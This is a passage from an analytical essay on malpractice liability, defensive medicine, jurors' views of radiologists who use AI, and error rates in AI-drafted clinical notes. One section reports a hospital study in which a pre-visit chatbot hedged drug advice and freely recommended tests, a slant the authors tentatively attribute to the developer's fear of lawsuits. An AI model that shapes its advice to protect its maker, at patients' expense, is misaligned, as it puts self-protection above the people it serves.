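Patients often don't know anyone made a mistake. The bookkeeper knows she bled, but she may not know that her antibiotic strengthens warfarin, and she probably never saw the note that left warfarin out. Sumner notes that some patients sue just to find out whether there was negligence. A patient whose injury began with a word missing from an AI draft has even less information, unless a lawyer thinks to ask how the clinic produced the note.

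### From claim to payment

Patients who do claim fare much better. Studdert and colleagues randomly sampled 1,452 closed claims from five insurers in four regions of the US. A physician reviewed each file, taking 1.6 hours on average, and scored from 1 to 6 how strongly the evidence suggested that a medical error had caused the injury. The researchers counted a score of 4 or more as an error.

By that test, 63% of the injuries resulted from error. Patients received payment in 73% of the claims that involved error and in 28% of those that did not. Payment became more likely as the evidence of error grew stronger, rising from 19% of claims with little or no evidence to 84% of those where the reviewer was virtually certain. Among paid claims, the average payment was $313,205 for claims without error and $521,560 for claims with error. Courts and insurers therefore sort claims reasonably well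 once patients bring them. Their most common mistake was to pay nothing for an error, which happened in about one claim in six.

These figures probably make the malpractice system look a little more accurate than it is. The reviewers knew how each claim had ended, which may have influenced their judgment. Reviewers of the same file agreed only moderately about whether there had been an error, and agreed least about missed or delayed diagnoses, which would include many mistakes by diagnostic software. The sample also contained many severe injuries, and 56% of its claims led to payment, well above the usual rate. *High and low-risk specialties experience with the U.S. medical malpractice system* (Carroll and Buddenbaum, 2013) found that 33% of claims in high-risk specialties and 28% in low-risk ones led to payment, using insurers' data from 1985 to 2008. Typical claims involving real error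 may therefore lead to payment less than 73% of the time.

Compensating patients is also slow and expensive. The average claim closed five years after the injury, and one in three took six years or more. Lawyers, experts and courts cost 54 cents for every dollar of compensation, but that dollar includes the patient's own legal fees. If the patient's lawyer keeps 35%, as Studdert and colleagues assume, the overhead is about 84 cents for every dollar that reaches a patient. That is not far below the dollar or more that Shavell cites for liability in general.

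If 1.53% of negligent injuries lead to a claim, and 73% of claims with real error lead to payment, then about 1.1% of negligent injuries lead to payment. The two rates come from different decades and different samples, so this is only a rough estimate.

### How often doctors face claims

Most doctors judge their risk by how often they and their colleagues face claims, and by that measure liability looks much more threatening. *Malpractice Risk According to Physician Specialty* (Jena, Seabury and colleagues, 2011) analyzed one nationwide insurer's files on 40,916 physicians from 1991 to 2005. Each year 7.4% of physicians faced a claim and 1.6% had a claim that led to payment. The share facing a claim each year ranged from 19.1% in neurosurgery to 2.6% in psychiatry, with 15.3% in general surgery and 5.2% in family medicine. The paper projected that by age 65, 99% of physicians in high-risk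 specialties and 75% in low-risk ones would have faced at least one claim.

A doctor can therefore expect to face a claim at some point, but any particular lapse has almost no chance of leading to one, because a career includes thousands of patients. The specialties that face the most claims don't necessarily have the largest payments. Pediatricians seldom faced claims, but their average payment was $520,924, compared with $344,811 for neurosurgeons, probably in part because an injured child may need care for decades.

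Paid malpractice claims have become much rarer. Schaffer and colleagues, in *Rates and Characteristics of Paid Malpractice Claims Among US Physicians by Specialty* (2017), counted every payment on a physician's behalf in the National Practitioner Data Bank from 1992 to 2014. The rate fell by 55.7%, from 20.1 to 8.9 paid claims per 1,000 physicians per year. It fell by 75.8% in pediatrics but only by 13.5% in cardiology, a change that could be due to chance. The average payment rose by 23.3% after inflation, to $353,473, but total payments per physician (the rate multiplied by the average payment) still fell from about $5,800 a year to about $3,100. If negligent injuries stayed about as common over the period, the chance that one led to payment more than halved.

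Estimates of how common claims have been in recent years differ. In *Medical liability claim frequency among U.S. physicians*, Hardiman (2026) reports on the American Medical Association's 2024 survey of 5,000 physicians. In that survey, 1.8% said they had been sued in the previous twelve months, down from 2.3% in 2016, and 28.7% had been sued at some point in their careers, down from 34.0%. Among obstetrician-gynecologists, 59.6% had been sued at some point, compared with 9.2% of psychiatrists. In *Fewer Physicians Report Being Sued but Medical Malpractice Claim Severity Keeps Rising*, Robert White, president of The Doctors Company, puts actual claim frequency at about 4.6% in 2025, down from 7.5% in 2016.

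Part of this gap may come from how people answer surveys. Between 7% and 10% of the AMA's respondents said they didn't know or preferred not to answer, and Hardiman left them out. Jena and colleagues had earlier found that doctors in low-risk specialties reported fewer claims to an AMA survey than insurers' files would suggest, perhaps because a claim carries more stigma where claims are rare. Insurers' figures also differ. White puts the average frequency of claims from 1991 to 2005 at roughly 17%, more than twice what Jena and colleagues found for the same years, so the two must be counting claims differently. Hardiman's long-run series starts with Jena's insurer figure of 7.4% and continues with survey answers, which probably makes the decline look steeper than it was. All the sources show that claims have become less frequent.

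The decline in paid claims may be leveling off. In *Exploring the National Practitioner Data Bank*, the MPL Association, which represents malpractice insurers, compared the number of paid claims in 2016–2020 with the number in 2021–2025. The count fell by 23% in New York and 10.8% in California, rose by 10.7% in Illinois, and changed by less than 5% in six other large states.

White puts the average payment on a physician's behalf at about $514,000 in 2025, about 20% more than in 2022 before adjusting for inflation. That is close to the $500,000 of harm in the running example. Becker's ASC's *Malpractice payouts soaring as cases fall 20%* reports a law firm's count of 11,388 payments for all types of health practitioners in 2024, totaling $4.93 billion. A few very large awards get most of the publicity. In 2025 a Utah judge awarded $951 million for a birth injury, more than nine times what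 insurers collected in malpractice premiums statewide that year.

### Why doctors rarely pay

Almost none of this money comes from the doctor who made the mistake. A patient's lawyer usually has good reason to settle within the limit of the doctor's insurance policy, because collecting more would mean going after the doctor's house and savings. Jena and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of payments exceeded $1 million, but they point out that the insurers' files would not have recorded any amount above the limit, so we can't tell from them exactly how often doctors pay the excess. Very large awards add little to a doctor's incentive to be careful, because no doctor could pay a meaningful part of $951 million.

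The doctor could still pay indirectly, through higher premiums, if the insurer sets each policyholder's premium by that person's own claims record, a practice called experience rating. White says that final premiums reflect claims experience along with underwriting, policy structure and credits, but he doesn't say how much weight claims experience gets. The Cato Institute said in 1991 that a doctor's record made very little difference. Neither source measures the effect, so it is uncertain how strong experience rating is in US malpractice insurance today.

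Strong experience rating would be hard to justify anyway, because claims are too rare for an insurer to learn much about an individual doctor. At the rate Schaffer and colleagues found for 2009–2014, the average physician would have one paid claim every 112 years. If a careless doctor had twice that risk, 91% of ordinary doctors and 84% of careless ones would have no paid claim over ten years, so an insurer would learn almost nothing from a clean record about whether a doctor reads AI drafts.

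Repeated claims against the same doctor are more informative. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims*, also led by Studdert, covered 66,426 claims paid against 54,099 physicians from 2005 through 2014. Since there were only 12,327 more claims than physicians, at least 77% of the physicians had just one paid claim. An insurer can reasonably charge the others more or decline to cover them. But Sumner, who accepts that past claims predict future ones, cites research suggesting that claims mostly reflect poor interpersonal skills. In some studies, the most knowledgeable physicians faced more suits than their peers. A surcharge for repeated claims may therefore teach doctors to be more polite, which would fit the study in which patients rated emergency physicians higher after a claim.

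Premiums also rise for reasons that have nothing to do with the individual doctor. According to the American Medical Association's *AMA research details toll of broken medical liability system*, they have now increased nationally for seven years in a row, and careful doctors pay the increase along with careless ones. White describes a market that has moved from insuring individual physicians toward insuring larger groups and health systems, so an employed doctor may never see the bill.

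### The $25 example with real numbers

I assume that each payment costs the doctor $25,000 (5% of the $500,000) in higher premiums and lost working time. I invented the 5% figure, and it may be too high for an employed doctor with fully paid insurance. The table applies it to different claim rates and compares the result with the $6 it costs to read the draft. It also shows what the hospital in the earlier example, if it paid all its own claims, would save by buying a $300,000 program that halves the risk from 200,000 unread drafts a year.

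| Share of negligent injuries that lead to a claim | Share that lead to payment | Doctor's saving per draft, bearing all of each payment | Doctor's saving per draft, bearing 5% | Hospital's yearly saving from the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (Localio and colleagues' estimate) | 1.1% | $0.28 | $0.01 | $28,000 |
| 3.2% (top of their margin of error) | 2.3% | $0.58 | $0.03 | $58,000 |
| 13% (the statewide ratio, which they consider too high) | 9.6% | $2.40 | $0.12 | $240,000 |
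| 33% (needed if the doctor bears everything) | 24% | $6.00 | $0.30 | $600,000 |

On the best estimate, an insured doctor saves about a cent by reading the draft. Even a doctor with no insurance would save only 28 cents, less than the value of six seconds of working time. In this example, the small number of claims would be enough to remove the incentive even without insurance, which is usually blamed for weak deterrence.

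The top row probably understates the risk for an injury as serious as the one in the example. Localio and colleagues' rate is an average over injuries of every severity, and in Studdert and colleagues' sample, 80% of claims involved significant or major disability or death. Patients with $500,000 of harm surely claim more often than patients who recover in a week. But if they claimed nine times as often as average, the figures would roughly match the third row, and an uninsured doctor would still save less than half of what the reading costs.

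The distress of being sued can't easily make up the difference either. If half of negligent injuries led to a claim, as the earlier arithmetic assumed, a doctor would have to dread each claim as much as a $240,000 loss to have enough incentive to read every draft. At a claim rate of 1.53%, that figure rises to about $7.8 million. A doctor who greatly overestimates the chance of a suit might still read every draft, but the incentive would then come from a mistaken belief.

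The hospital's result is more surprising, because the economic case for liability looked strongest there. The program was well worth buying when one negligent injury in five led to payment, but on the best estimate it saves only $28,000 a year. Unread drafts would cause ten avoidable injuries a year at the hospital, but it would face a claim over them only about once every six or seven years, so its managers could easily conclude that the scribe was working well.

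A hospital that pays its own claims has a financial reason to take any precaution that costs less than about a ninetieth of the harm it prevents. Some precautions cost that little, particularly software changes that a vendor makes once for all its customers, but paying doctors to spend two minutes on every note costs more.

A damage cap that saves a doctor a cent per draft can't change the doctor's financial incentive much. If caps did cause the rise in preventable injuries that Zabinski and Black found, they probably did so by changing hospitals' general spending on safety or doctors' beliefs about their liability risk.

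### Claims that involve AI

None of the claim figures above separates out injuries in which AI played a part, so they can't show how common such injuries are. Individual cases have begun to appear, such as the Alabama suit over a heart-screening tool and the first claims reported by NHS Resolution in England. In the US, *Will AI-related malpractice increase in the coming years?* (Shryock, 2026) described AI as a source of new and evolving legal risks in February, but gave no number of claims.

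A claim that involves AI can also be hard to recognize. If the bookkeeper sued, the insurer would probably record a medication error by a family doctor. Nobody reading that record would know that software had drafted the note unless someone had asked and written it down. The federal register would also omit money that a software vendor paid on its own account, because the National Practitioner Data Bank's *Data Analysis Tool* (2026) defines a malpractice payment as one made for the benefit of a licensed practitioner. If more responsibility shifted to vendors, as the AMA wants, the register would miss more of the injuries.

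Claims also lag behind injuries. In Studdert and colleagues' sample, patients filed an average of two years after the injury, and the claim took another three years to close. White says that insurers may need three to five years to learn whether a year's premiums were high enough. At the sample's five-year average, the typical payment that reached the Data Bank in 2026 concerned care from about 2021. The AMA's survey found that physicians' use of AI has nearly doubled since 2023, so most of the injuries from its recent spread have yet to produce a closed claim. A patient injured this year by a prescription that software renewed in Utah might file in 2028 and receive payment in 2031.

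Waiting will not produce many claims either. In the example, if doctors signed 10 million drafts without reading them, there would be 500 injuries that reading would have prevented. At Localio and colleagues' rate, these would lead to about eight claims, scattered among many insurers over several years. A count that low would be equally consistent with careful use of AI scribes and with no one reading the notes.

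## Defensive medicine and how jurors judge doctors who use AI

An insured doctor saves about a cent by reading an AI-drafted note, so money alone gives doctors almost no reason to read one. Yet *Defensive healthcare practice* (Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues, 2024) cites many surveys in which 80–90% of clinicians or more say they practice defensive medicine, meaning that they order tests and treatments, or turn patients away, mainly to lower their risk of being sued. Doctors act on the risk they imagine, which is often much larger than the real one. Fear of a suit can therefore affect how they use AI, but it may lead them to order another scan when checking the software's work would help the patient more.

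### What doctors do when they fear a suit

*Defensive Medicine* (Katz, 2019) describes a doctor who sent a man home in 2004 with back pain and an infected leg. The man had an abscess near his spine that paralyzed him, and he died nine months later. The lawsuit settled for $400,000. Six years after the first visit, the same doctor saw another patient with back pain and a skin infection on the leg. He ordered an MRI that he would normally have skipped, almost entirely because of the earlier suit. It showed an abscess, and the patient recovered well after surgery.

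That MRI was defensive medicine by the usual definition, which depends on the doctor's main motive and not on whether the test helped. We can't tell from one lucky scan how many others found nothing, but the case illustrates why researchers have trouble separating waste from caution, since the same order can be both.

Katz distinguishes assurance behavior (doing more than the patient needs) from avoidance behavior (declining risky procedures or patients). Both could occur with AI. A radiologist might order a second scan because software flagged a shadow they consider harmless, or might refuse to use the software.

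Lorenc and colleagues reviewed 17 interview-based studies of defensive practice, seven from the UK and one from the US. Most participants could name few treatment decisions, apart from cesareans, that fear of liability had changed. The change they described most often was writing more in the record. Ambient scribes could make this habit worse. A doctor who wants a long note for self-protection can now get one with little effort, and a missing drug name is harder to notice in a long note.

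Participants described a general unease, fed by hearsay, and few had actual lawsuits in mind. The unease grew when they felt their colleagues or hospital would not support them. Consistent with this, Katz reports that 68% of physicians in the five US states with the highest malpractice risk said they practiced defensive medicine, compared with 64% in the five states with the lowest. If fear varies this little with risk, legislatures can't expect doctors to respond very precisely to changes in the size of awards.

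### What defensive medicine costs

The most widely used US estimate, by Michelle Mello and colleagues in 2010, put the cost of the whole liability system, including defensive medicine, at $55.6 billion in 2008, or 2.4% of health spending, as *Does Defensive Medicine Change the Behaviors of Vascular Surgeons?* reports. Defensive medicine accounted for $45.6 billion of that, most of it in hospitals, according to *Defensive medicine through the lens of the managerial perspective*. That is about 2% of health spending. Katz attributes 2.8% and $55 billion to defensive medicine alone, apparently mistaking the total for the defensive medicine portion. Other estimates range from $46 billion to $300 billion, and the highest count every kind of waste in health care.

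Katz also cites a study of inpatient wards that classed 2.9% of costs as purely defensive and another 10.1% as partly defensive. The second figure depends on how much a doctor's worry about being sued must influence the decision to order a test before that test counts as partly defensive. Most of this research consists of surveys, in which doctors who dislike malpractice law have a reason to exaggerate.

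Extra spending does seem to protect doctors from claims. In another study Katz describes, doctors whose hospital patients cost about $39,000 each had a 0.3% yearly risk of a claim, compared with 1.5% for doctors whose patients cost about $20,000. If each doctor treated 100 such patients a year, the higher spenders would use about $2 million more care a year and avoid one claim every 83 years, which is about $160 million per claim avoided. Much of that care surely helped patients, and the two groups of doctors may have had different kinds of patients. Still, no doctor would spend that much of their own money to avoid a claim, whereas here insurers and patients pay for the care.

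### Soldiers who cannot sue

The best evidence on defensive medicine comes from the US military. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used a rule that bars active-duty service members from suing over care they receive from military doctors on base. Service members can sue over care at civilian hospitals, and their families can sue in either place.

| Patient | Military hospital | Civilian hospital |
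|---|---|---|
| Active-duty service member | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Family member or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

Military hospitals may treat everyone differently from civilian ones, so Frakes and Gruber could not just compare service members on and off base. They used the other patients to measure the difference between hospitals, much as Zabinski and Black used states without new caps. For example, if care on base cost 3% less than care off base for family members and 8% less for service members, the difference of 5 percentage points would be the estimated effect of losing the right to sue.

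Patients also partly choose where to go, and sicker ones might choose differently, so Frakes and Gruber looked at 15 base hospitals that closed between 2003 and 2013, including the old Walter Reed hospital in Washington. A closure moves patients whether or not they are unusually sick. When a hospital closed, patients who had lived within 40 miles became 23% less likely to have their inpatient care on a base. Afterward, the intensity of treatment for service members, who had gained the right to sue, rose by about 3–4% relative to other patients.

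Overall, the two economists estimate that immunity reduced inpatient spending by about 5%. Doctors did 22% less diagnostic testing, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). These tests include X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings and endoscopies.

The estimated effect on spending varies in size with the method, but not in direction. For urgent conditions, which bring patients in on weekends as well as weekdays and leave them little choice of hospital, the reduction was about 2–4%. When Frakes and Gruber included children and people over 60, whom they otherwise left out, the reduction was about 5% in the simple comparison and 10–13% in the version that used closures and distance from a base. In that wider sample, it was still about 5% when they compared patients of the same doctor, so it does not merely reflect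 thriftier doctors working on bases.

Patients who couldn't sue did no worse on any measure the economists used: deaths within 90 days and within a year, unplanned readmissions, and avoidable safety incidents such as those in the damage-cap studies. NBER's summary says the results on outcomes are not conclusive, and Frakes and Gruber themselves call their evidence "suggestive." Service members are healthier than most hospital patients, and fewer than one admission in 200 in the sample ended in death within 90 days. A missed test might do more harm to a frail 80-year-old. Military doctors are also more likely than other doctors to earn a salary. Doctors who earn a fee for each test have another reason to order it, and nobody knows whether that would make fear of suits matter more or less.

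This study partly answers the objection that research on damage caps can't show what happens when nobody can sue. It compares care under the threat of a suit with care under no liability at all. The threat led to a good deal more testing but no measurable improvement in safety. Doctors may also respond more strongly here than to damage caps, because a simple rule about which patients can sue is easier to learn than the details of a state's cap.

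The study is weaker evidence about AI-drafted notes, because the medical record shows tests much more clearly than it shows careful reading. Fear of being sued might increase testing by a fifth or more without leading doctors to spend any more time on a draft.

### When the software is defensive too

Developers also worry about lawsuits, and their caution can affect what patients are told before they see a doctor. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. Randomly chosen patients were given access to a chatbot before their appointment, and 17% of them used it. The chatbot attached a warning 88% of the time when it discussed antibiotics, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time when it discussed them.

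Access to the chatbot raised the share of visits with a diagnostic test by 2.7 percentage points, from 23%, and lowered the share with a prescription by 4.6 points, from 87%. Total spending didn't change. The effects appeared mainly among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input.

Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's slant to developers' fear of liability. They note that OpenAI's published guidelines at the time listed protecting the company from legal harm as an aim. A developer risks a suit if its chatbot recommends a drug that harms someone, but not if it recommends an unnecessary test. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. There is also a good medical reason for a chatbot that can't examine the patient to suggest a test before a drug. Some of the change may have been an improvement, since Chinese doctors are known to overprescribe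 antibiotics. Either way, liability can lead to more testing through the software as well as through the doctor.

### A missed bleed, with and without AI

Doctors who fear a lawsuit are partly guessing how a jury would see them. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and their group at Brown University tested how a jury would see radiologists who use AI. They published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025, and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the details.

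The researchers recruited 1,334 adults and gave each one a written account of a lawsuit against a radiologist. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The other 682 read about a radiologist who had missed a sign of cancer in the chest of a patient who died after a delay in treatment. The participants said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and the researchers counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

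Each participant read one of five versions. In some, the researchers disclosed one of two error rates they had set for the software. The false omission rate, the share of scans the software passes as normal that are in fact abnormal, was 1%. The false discovery rate, the share of its flags that are false alarms, was 50%.

| Version of the case | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
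|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, 1% false omission rate disclosed | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, 50% false discovery rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the bleed case, when the software correctly flagged the bleed and the radiologist overruled it, the share of jurors siding with the patient rose by almost 17 points. When the software also missed the bleed, the share fell by only six points, which could easily be chance. So the software's disagreement hurt a radiologist who was wrong more than its agreement helped.

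Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty." In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, he suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right. That may be part of the explanation, but a juror could reach the same verdict for a better reason. A careful radiologist looks harder after a warning, so overruling a correct warning and missing the bleed is stronger evidence of carelessness than missing it unprompted.

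Disclosing the error rates helped the radiologist in the bleed case, but it helped less in the cancer case, where the differences of six or seven points may be due to chance in groups of roughly 130 people. Bernstein and colleagues think that hearing about the software's mistakes reminds jurors that radiologists make them too. Jurors who heard the 1% rate may also have reasoned that the bleed must have been hard to see, since the software rarely misses one.

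The effect of the 50% figure is harder to defend. It means that half of the flagged scans do show bleeding, and the doctors were about to give this patient t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes a brain bleed worse. An even chance of a bleed is an excellent reason to get a second opinion before giving the drug. But a participant could take the figure to mean that the software is wrong half the time, so that ignoring it is reasonable. In this case, the disclosure seems to have made jurors more lenient toward a decision that they had reason to judge more harshly.

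### Reading the scan twice

The same group then asked whether the radiologist's way of working matters. In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 adults read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the CT scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received t-PA, which caused irreversible brain damage. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), participants were first told that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use.

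In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI, then again with the AI's result, and reached the same wrong conclusion. Of the 142 people who judged the single reading, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) who judged the double reading. If the two workflows made no difference to people's judgments, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about twice in 10,000 repetitions of the experiment.

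The single-reading result closely matches the 72.9% in the earlier experiment, so the penalty for overruling a correct flag looks fairly robust. Double reading reduced the radiologist's liability to roughly the level of the earlier case without AI, but not below it.

It isn't clear which part of the routine persuaded participants. The radiologist in this case rejected the software's finding, which doesn't fit one interpretation reported in AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, that a single reading looks like passive deference to the software. Participants may have seen two readings as more work than one, or they may have trusted a judgment that the radiologist formed before seeing the software's answer. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of the study, leaves both possibilities open. A third version,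 with two readings after the flag, would have separated them. The study also didn't test whether reading twice helps when the software misses the bleed.

The legal benefit of a second reading pays for little of the time it takes. Suppose a radiologist overrules a correct flag once in every 10,000 scans, the injury does $500,000 of harm, and 1.53% of such injuries lead to a claim, the New York rate. Suppose too that every claim reaches a jury and the radiologist pays the whole award. Cutting the chance of losing by 22 percentage points would save about 17 cents per scan, which buys three or four seconds of a doctor's time at the rate used earlier. The radiologist would have to read every scan without the AI first, because nobody knows in advance which ones the software will flag.

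Reading twice therefore has to be justified by its benefit to patients. Bernstein and colleagues expect an independent first reading to reduce automation bias and make diagnosis more accurate, but their experiment measured only what jurors think of the practice.

### Following advice about treatment

Jurors are more forgiving of doctors when the software recommends a treatment than when it points to something on an image, as radiology software mostly does. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended standard or nonstandard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed. They found that accepting advice to give standard care reduced the doctor's risk of liability, but rejecting advice to give nonstandard care gave no similar protection.

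Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with the same kind of story. A patient with ovarian cancer receives a standard or an unusual dose of chemotherapy after her doctor consults the hospital's AI system, and the dose harms her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The averages are easier to interpret when grouped by the care she received.

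| Who rated the doctor | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

Among US adults, the software's support added 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose added 0.29 points whatever the software had recommended. Accepting and rejecting unusual advice therefore scored nearly the same, because a doctor who accepts it gains the 0.42 points but loses the 0.29. German physicians gave more weight to the software (about 0.5 points, against 0.2 for the standard dose), while German adults gave more weight to the standard dose.

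Price and colleagues had predicted that the software's advice would make no legal difference, but for these US participants it mattered slightly more than the standard of care did. The effects are small, though, and even the least popular decision scored above the midpoint of the scale. We also can't infer a verdict from a rating of 4.74. About half of the US participants failed an attention check or dropped out, so the results come from the more careful readers.

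The German physicians matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, who might judge a colleague more kindly than the public does, as the physicians in this sample did. Bernstein's group recruited only lay people, so nobody yet knows whether radiologists would be as hard as lay people on a colleague who overruled a correct flag.

### How far a mock verdict carries

All of these participants read about a page of text alone and then answered. In a real trial, experts for each side would argue for days about how visible the bleed was. The participants never saw the scan, and they might have judged the radiologist differently if a neuroradiologist had testified that half the profession would have missed the bleed. Tacconelli's participants also learned that nobody disputed the cause of the injury, though real defendants usually do.

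Bernstein's participants probably sided with patients more often than real jurors would. More than half did so even in the version without AI, whereas in the trials that Sumner describes, patients won only about half of the cases with strong evidence of negligence. The differences between versions are therefore more reliable than the percentages.

Participants also didn't deliberate. Jury researchers have generally found that discussion pushes a jury toward the side its initial majority favored, which could enlarge the effect. If each of twelve jurors independently had a 56.3% chance of siding with the patient, seven or more would start on the patient's side in about 56% of juries. At 72.9%, the share would be about 92%. The 17-point gap between individual jurors would become a 36-point gap in initial jury majorities. Expert testimony could narrow the gap, but no one has run the experiment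 with both deliberation and expert testimony.

Most claims settle, but lawyers settle based on what they think a jury would do. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author of the 2026 study, says in Penn State's account of it, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, that such results could help hospitals decide whether to settle. For a claim worth $500,000, raising the patient's chance of winning from 56.3% to 72.9% adds $83,000 to the expected award. Other radiologists would never hear about the higher settlement, and the radiologist in the case would never learn the reasoning behind it.

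The radiology experiments let participants side with either the patient or the radiologist. A real case might include the hospital or the vendor, and some jurors may want to blame the software. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 US adults to divide fault in cases involving generative AI, such as one about a weight-loss plan and one about lost data. At first, 36% of participants put some of the blame on the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again.

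Some of the blame went to the company that deployed the system, but it often moved to the person using it or to the victim. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases where people had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted. None of the four stories was a malpractice claim against a doctor, so the results are only weak evidence of what might happen in one. If the pattern holds, jurors could shift blame from the software to the doctor who used it, or to a patient who followed a chatbot's advice. In most states, a patient's own share of the fault reduces the award.

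### Which conduct pays

For a radiologist who wants to avoid losing a suit, the easiest course is to agree whenever the software flags something. Baird, quoted by Penn State, says disagreeing is now too risky, because if the radiologist turns out to be wrong, "this will be used against you." Patients then face anxiety and follow-up tests. A radiologist can also lose a suit by agreeing, but the radiology experiments didn't measure that risk. In every version, the radiologist's mistake was to miss something. No participant read about, for example, a stroke patient who went without t-PA and lost the use of an arm because the radiologist had accepted a false alarm. A radiologist who knows only these results would wrongly conclude that accepting false alarms carries no legal risk.

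Ordering another test is a compromise between accepting the software's flag and overruling it, and the military study suggests that doctors who fear suits will often choose it. Whether the test is wasteful depends on how often the flags are right and how much harm a correct one prevents. If a follow-up scan costs $500 and confirming a bleed prevents $100,000 of harm, the scan is worth ordering when more than one flag in 200 is right. If the finding is a small nodule whose early treatment prevents only $5,000 of harm, more than one flag in ten has to be right. A doctor thinking about a jury has little reason to treat the two flags differently. Hospitals and vendors can at least let doctors tell them apart by publishing the software's real error rates.

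The results give radiologists some reason to read the scan before looking at the AI's output. Of the habits jurors rewarded, this is the only one that probably makes patients safer. It would also be easy to prove, since the system could record the radiologist's first opinion before showing the AI's flag. None of these studies asked participants to judge a doctor who signed an AI-drafted note, the most common case in practice. A reasonable guess is that jurors would again favor a doctor with a visible routine, such as confirming each medicine with the patient, over one who only said they had read the draft.

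Using AI can lower a radiologist's overall legal risk because the AI penalty applies only to bleeds that the radiologist still misses. Suppose a radiologist without AI would miss 100 bleeds over some period, and jurors would side with 56 of those patients. Software flags 80 of the 100, and the radiologist heeds half of the flags. That leaves 40 bleeds missed despite a flag and 20 that neither caught. At the rates in the experiment, jurors would side with 29 patients in the first group and 10 in the second, or 39 in all. Each overruled flag carries more legal risk than a miss without AI, but on these assumptions the radiologist's overall risk is lower as long as they heed more than about one correct flag in five.

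The answer changes if the flag makes a suit more likely. Most injured patients never learn that anyone made a mistake, but a lawyer could use a saved flag to find it. If a missed bleed with a flag on file were twice as likely to produce a claim as one without, the 39 would become the equivalent of 68, and the radiologist would do better without the software unless they acted on at least three of every five correct flags. This gives doctors a reason to prefer software that keeps poor records, when patients need good ones.

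Economic theory also predicts that doctors' use of AI won't rise or fall steadily with liability. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a developer and a physician together, and finds that the physician may use AI too little when liability is moderate, mainly because of legal worry. When liability is high, the developer invests more in accuracy, and the physician may rely on AI too much. As with the arithmetic above, nobody has tested this prediction on real doctors.

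The experiments didn't test how jurors would treat a radiologist who had the software and left it off, because participants in the versions without AI read nothing about AI. In a real trial, the patient's lawyer would tell jurors that the hospital had bought a program that could have flagged the bleed, and would ask why the radiologist didn't use it.

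## Do clinicians catch AI errors before they sign?

A visible routine for checking AI drafts would probably help a doctor in front of a jury, but it helps patients only if it finds the mistakes. The running example assumed that a doctor who read a draft would catch three of every four harmful mistakes. If the real share is much lower, patients would still be injured even if fear of a lawsuit made doctors read every word.

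The answer differs for notes and decisions. Doctors checking an AI-drafted note can compare it with their memory of the visit. When they check a suggested diagnosis, they often have only their own judgment to compare it with, and the suggestion may already have changed that judgment.

### What ambient scribes get wrong

In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, volunteered to use an ambient scribe for two months and produced 7,545 notes with it. The physicians graded 356 of their own drafts and found an omission in 18%, invented content in 11.5%, and real remarks that the software had misplaced or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3% (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). About a third of the drafts had some fault. Most faults were minor, but 19 drafts (5.3%) contained one that the physician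 thought could seriously harm the patient if left uncorrected. One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan, and another wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes.

These figures include only the faults that physicians noticed while looking for them, so the true rates are probably higher. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) describes a test of two commercial scribes using scripts based on 11 real visits. Medical residents found 127 errors, including 88 omissions, in 44 drafts, and 31 of the drafts had at least one error.

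*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) is the newest audit and the strictest about evidence. It ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. An AI model proposed possible errors, and two models from different companies then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the 565 notes. One note replaced a patient's ibuprofen for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Another recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, though the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. That error could have kept aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

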